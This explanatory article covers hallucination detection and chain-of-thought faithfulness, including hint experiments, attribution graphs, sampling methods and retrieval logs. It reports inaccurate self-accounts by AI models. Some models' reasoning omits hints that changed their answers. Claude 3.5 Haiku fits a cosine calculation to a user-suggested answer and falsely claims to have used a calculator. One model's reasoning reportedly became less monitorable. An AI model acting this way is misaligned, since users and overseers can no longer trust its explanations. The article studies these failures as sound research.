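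Benchmarks can hide this problem because many contain equal numbers of hallucinated and correct answers. Others select difficult questions. Bang and colleagues point out that HaluEval 2.0 keeps the questions most likely to cause hallucinations, so it may overstate how common hallucinations are in ordinary use.

### Checks for a sound study

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with simple rules and linear probes, and testing it on a dataset not used to train or tune it. They also suggest changing the logic of the test sentences, citing earlier work in which SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance when sentences contained a negation. Studies of attention logs need further checks beyond these.

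1. **Labels.** People should label a random sample of the answers, so that readers can estimate how often the judge model is wrong. Each label should belong to an answer that the model under study wrote in the recorded run. RAGTruth's models chose their words partly at random, so asking the same question again may produce a different answer, to which the old label no longer applies.
2. **Data split.** All answers to one prompt should fall on the same side of the split between training and test data. RAGTruth has 17,790 answers to only 2,965 prompts, so a random split by answer would put most prompts on both sides.
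3. **Rival explanations.** The study should train the same type of classifier on answer length, on the question alone and on the text of the answer. It can then report how much the attention features add, with a confidence interval, separately for each task.
4. **Kinds of error.** Scores for misread passages, unfamiliar subjects and misleading associations should appear separately. A single average depends heavily on how many of each the dataset happens to contain.
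5. **Use.** The study should fix the threshold in advance and report the share of correct flags at a realistic rate of hallucination. For long answers, it should also test whether the detector marks the wrong detail, which RAGTruth's labels of individual passages make possible.

When a model answers from a supplied document, an investigator can remove almost all the effects of length and wording by changing the passage and keeping the answer the same. In the library example, one version of the passage gives 1954 for the new library, and the other swaps the two dates. The investigator collects runs in which the model answers "1931" for each version. That answer is false for only one version, so a detector that still separates the two sets of runs must be using the relation between the answer and the passage.

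## What can be read from systems in use

Anyone can swap the dates in a passage given to a commercial system by editing the prompt, but users of closed models can't get the internal records needed to see how the swap changes a detector's score. They can inspect the model's written reasoning, usually as a summary, and some models' token probabilities. They can also ask the same question repeatedly. If they built the application, they can log the documents and tool results that went into each prompt.

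The company that runs a closed model has the model's internal records, so it could apply a probe to live traffic. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) mentions "realtime monitoring" as an area of investment, but doesn't describe a monitor that reads internal states to flag hallucinations.

### Combining several answers

A model that picks its tokens partly at random can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose ten runs of the library question give 1954 six times, 1931 three times and 1948 once.

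Self-consistency is a majority vote over final answers. The program discards the reasoning and returns the most common answer, here 1954. Its share of the answers, 60%, is a rough measure of confidence. The method works well when a program can easily compare the answers, as with years or multiple-choice options.

Semantic entropy also works for longer answers, because it first groups them by meaning. Typically, a second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the entropy is

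$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

For shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this gives 0.90. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree and $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ if they all differ. (Some versions weight the answers by their token probabilities instead of counting them.)

Without the grouping, differences in wording would look like uncertainty. Suppose the six answers of 1954 used three different wordings (appearing three times, twice and once) and the three answers of 1931 used two (appearing twice and once). Treating each wording as a separate answer raises the entropy to 1.70, although the distribution of years is unchanged.

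| Behaviour of the model | Answers of 1954 | Answers of 1931 | Other years | Majority answer | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually reads the passage correctly | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1954 | 0.90 |
| Usually takes the wrong date | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1931 | 0.33 |
| Guesses without the passage | 1 | 1 | 8, all different | None | 2.30 |

Both methods would detect the guessing in the third row. The majority answer in the second row is wrong but has lower entropy than the correct answer in the first row.

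Taking more samples doesn't help when the model usually gets a question wrong, because more samples only give a better estimate of what the model tends to answer. Suppose the correct answer is 1954, but each independent run gives 1931 with probability 0.7 and 1954 otherwise. A single answer is wrong 70% of the time, and the majority of 11 answers is wrong 92% of the time.

How often a wrong answer dominates from the start depends on the task. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this on mathematical problems by restarting small Qwen3 models 50 times from each step of their reasoning. In 1% to 3% of wrong responses, most restarts reached the same wrong answer from the first step onwards, but the figure was 12.4% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model with its long reasoning mode on. Sampling should therefore expose many errors on such problems, though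 a wrong answer with less than half the probability can still win a vote if the other answers are scattered. Sampling may expose fewer errors on questions about two similar dates, because there are fewer ways for the samples to differ.

Token probabilities have the same weakness as samples. A probability of 0.9 for "1931" measures how likely the model is to write that date, not whether the date is correct for the library. Token probabilities can also hide uncertainty in reasoning models. Once the model has written "the new one opened in 1931", the probability of 1931 as the final answer may be close to 1, even if a second attempt at the reasoning would have led to 1954.

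The user has to change the prompt to expose a consistent error. For the example in the second row of the table, the user could delete the sentence about the old library and ask ten more times. If 1931 no longer appears in the answers, the model probably misread the passage. ContextCite uses the same removal test, but with exact probabilities instead of repeated answers.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

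Written reasoning appears to explain the answer directly, but it may omit something that influenced it. Researchers test this by planting a hint.

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. If the answer changes to the hinted option, count the hint as influential.
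4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Among answers influenced by a hint, the faithfulness rate is the share whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that this rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 in Anthropic's 2025 experiment.

Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The five kinds that added text to the prompt changed 10,276 answers to the hinted option. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint or only mentioned it. In a second method, certain key phrases counted as acknowledgement and the remaining cases went to three other models. Young also searched the reasoning and the final answer, each on its own, for words related to the hint. The table gives all four rates for eight of the models.

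| Model | Sonnet's judgement | Key phrases, then three judges | Hint words in reasoning | Hint words in answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
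| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

The other four models scored between 56.3% and 62.8% by Sonnet's judgement. Model size explained little of the variation.

The choice of judge can greatly change a model's rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models when Sonnet is the judge and first by the other method. The three judges also read at most 4,000 characters of reasoning, roughly 1,000 tokens, while OLMo-3-7B-Think's median was 3,818 tokens, so they could easily miss an acknowledgement near the end.

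Three experiments found quite different rates for DeepSeek-R1: 39% in Anthropic's, 74.8% in Young's, and 59% in Chua and Evans's *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, which probably made them easier to notice and mention. A single rate is therefore not a general measure of how far to trust a model's reasoning. Comparing models within one experiment is more informative. Chua and Evans found a rate of only 7% for the DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

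In Young's experiment, the models acknowledged hints from a stolen answer key most often, at 79.4%, and hints about a supposed earlier answer of their own least often, at 35.5%. Noise may account for part of the low rate. Young counts every switch to the hinted option as the hint's effect, but any change to a prompt can alter a few answers. Moving the hinted option to the top of the list, without adding text, made the models switch to that option 186 times. If 186 of the 650 switches after hints about an earlier answer were accidental and unacknowledged, the models acknowledged the hint in about 50% of the rest.

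The last two columns of the table matter most to users of hosted models. The hint usually appeared in GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning but never in its answer. Young interprets this as suppression, though a short answer to a multiple-choice question would rarely discuss its sources anyway. Someone who can see only the answer misses most of the acknowledgements, and someone who gets a summary of the reasoning sees them only if the summary kept them.

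Planted hints are unusual, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies each answer differently. A user can check any system for this by asking whether the new library opened before the old one, and then whether the old one opened before the new one. If the model answers yes both times, at least one of its justifications is wrong. The paper finds that reasoning models are more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

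In September 2026, OpenAI stated that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less monitorable, that is, less useful for overseeing the model.

### A calculation fitted to a suggested answer

In hint experiments, researchers use changes in a model's answer to infer what influenced the model. Anthropic also used attribution graphs to trace one such influence inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. In the prompt, the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4.

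The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The graph traced the 0.8 back to the suggested 4 and to the coming multiplication by 5. The model had in effect divided 4 by 5 and presented the result as a cosine. (With the angle in radians, the true value is about 0.76.)

The researchers then weakened the features for "4", "5" and the division, which made 0.8 less likely. When they changed the suggested answer, the reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. They compared this with a problem that required the square root of 0.64, which the model can work out. The graph contained a step for the square root of 64, and the model always found 8, whatever answer the prompt suggested.

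These cases are good evidence that the model can produce written steps either way, but they don't show how often it does each, because the researchers chose prompts where they already suspected what they would find. Anthropic also says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that understanding a graph takes a few hours even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

A model's explanation of its answer can also be wrong when the prompt doesn't suggest one. Claude adds 36 and 59 using one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it describes the standard method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from human explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it.

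The cosine case also shows why "faithful" needs a careful definition. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires information to pass from the prompt $P$ through the written reasoning $C$ to the answer $A$. One of its criteria, sufficiency, is that the reasoning determines the answer. In that case the conditional mutual information

$$I(P;A \mid C)$$

is close to zero, which means that someone who has the reasoning could not predict the answer any better by also reading the prompt. The cosine example would probably meet this criterion, since 4 follows from the written steps. But the steps themselves came from the suggested answer, and the reasoning conceals this.

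*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) treats the validity of the steps separately from the correctness of the answer. Users can check the steps themselves if they can see the full reasoning. For the cosine problem, they could find the false step with a calculator, but this wouldn't show them why the model wrote it.

### Which written steps change the answer

Even when the reasoning contains no false statement, readers may misjudge which parts of it mattered. Du and colleagues measured a step's importance by its advantage, the change it makes to the chance of the final answer:

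$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

$V(s)$ is the share of restarts from the text before the step that reach the original answer, and $Q(s,a)$ is the share that reach it when the step is included. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark didn't change the chance of reaching the final answer. The second, where the model found a sign error in a point's position, raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

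In most of these experiments, only about 2% of steps clearly changed the chance. Du and colleagues trained models to identify these steps from the text alone. When the final answer was wrong, the best models reached a PR-AUC of about 0.30, where guessing would score 0.02 and noise in the measurements limited the best possible score to roughly 0.6. They reached at most 0.10 when the final answer was right. The models may have done better on wrong answers partly because the decisive step in those responses was often the one that announced the answer, which gave them an easy cue.

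Restarting can also show the effect of a hint. On 100 questions of moral judgement, 58% of a small reasoning model's responses contained at least one step that clearly changed how likely the model was to give its answer. With a hint in the prompt, 15% did. Du and colleagues plot one example, in which the model was almost certain to give the hinted answer before it wrote any reasoning.

A reasoning step with little or no advantage may still be necessary. If the model would write an equivalent step in nearly every restart, including it barely changes the chance of reaching the answer, even though the model couldn't solve the problem without such a step.

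This test needs the full reasoning and a way to restart the model partway through, which hosted systems often don't offer. According to an Anthropic support article, the company's interface returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks. For some accounts and models, it also rejects requests that keep an old block but change the messages before it. In those cases, an investigator can't keep the reasoning, change the passage and test which of the two the answer follows. They can only discard the block and let the model continue without it.

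### Open models as stand-ins

If a closed model can't be opened, an investigator might study an open one and assume that both work alike. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested this assumption with two measures. Both use the log-odds of two possible answers, such as "true" and "false":

$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{true}\mid x) - \log P(\text{false}\mid x).$$

Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation between two models' log-odds over a set of prompts. Attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between the two models' changes $\ell(x) - \ell(x_{\setminus i})$ from deleting one sentence $i$ at a time. A value of 1 means that one model's numbers match the other's exactly after rescaling, and 0 means that they don't help predict the other's. Two models could both strongly favour 1954, one because of the passage and the other from memory. Their predictions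 would agree, but deleting the sentence about the new library would affect only the first model.

Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test used 3,270 true-or-false questions about short passages. They had full access to five models and queried the other six, including three large Llama models, through interfaces that return token probabilities.

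| Comparison (median over pairs of models) | Squared correlation |
|---|---|
| Predictions, open model with hosted model | 0.67 |
| Effects of deleting a sentence, open model with hosted model | 0.40 |
| Effects of deleting a word, open model with hosted model | 0.13 |
| Average attention, open model with open model | 0.90 |
| Attention in an open model with effects of deletion in a hosted model | 0.001 |

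Models that agree on the answer often disagree about which sentences support it. Much of their agreement on predictions comes from giving the same answers. Among questions with the same right answer, typical prediction fidelity over all pairs fell from 0.72 to between 0.41 and 0.50, close to attribution fidelity.

The attention results matter most to anyone who hopes to use an open model's attention log. Different models distribute their attention very similarly, but attention hardly predicts whether a sentence raises or lowers the log-odds, partly because attention weights have no sign. Among sentences from the passage, attention accounts for 12% to 14% of how much the size of the effect varies between sentences, ignoring its direction.

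Qwen2.5-14B is a better stand-in for GPT-4o on some questions than on others. Chlenski and colleagues looked at how strongly Qwen's answer to each question depended on a single sentence. In the third of questions where this dependence was strongest, the sentence that most influenced Qwen also most influenced GPT-4o in 82% of cases. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question matched GPT-4o in 63% of cases, and a random choice would match in 29%. For the remaining questions, Qwen matched GPT-4o in 47% of cases. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the questions where the two models agreed on the most influential sentence.

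These figures cover questions with a fixed set of possible answers, and in a typical pair, both models were right on 72% of them. Agreement could be lower on errors, and an open model that reads the passage correctly can't show why a closed one misread it. The study also excludes Claude and the GPT-5 family, because their interfaces don't normally provide the necessary probabilities. For these systems, deleting a sentence from the passage and sampling new answers from the closed model itself is more direct than studying an open model in its place.

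### Retrieval and tool records

Many applications search for documents before the model answers. If the search finds only a page about the old library, the model may answer 1931 because 1954 appears nowhere in the prompt. Its attention log could look normal, with much of the weight on "1931", just as it would if the prompt had contained both dates and the model had chosen the wrong one.

A retrieval log can show whether the program supplied the evidence only if the log stores the search query, the documents found, their ranking and the exact text the program put in the prompt. A list of links isn't enough, because pages change and programs often pass on only an extract.

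| What the log contains | Where the answer "1931" probably went wrong |
|---|---|
| A query about the old library | The search request |
| A suitable query, but no document with the right date | The search or the document collection |
| A document with the right date that the program left out or cut short | The selection of text |
| The right passage in the prompt | The model, which misread the passage or relied on memory |
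| A document that gives 1931 for the new library | The source, which the model repeated accurately |

The prompt's text alone would show that 1954 is missing, but not whether the search failed to find it or the program discarded it. In the fourth row, the log can't help any further, so the investigator has to use removal tests, or internal records if the model is open.

Investigators can also use tool records to check what a model says about its own actions. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the cosine problem without a suggested answer, it claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none. If the log contains no calculator call, such a claim is false. If the log does contain a call, the investigator can compare the number the calculator returned with the number in the answer. For example, if a tool returned 1954 and the model then wrote 1931, the error did not come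 from the tool.
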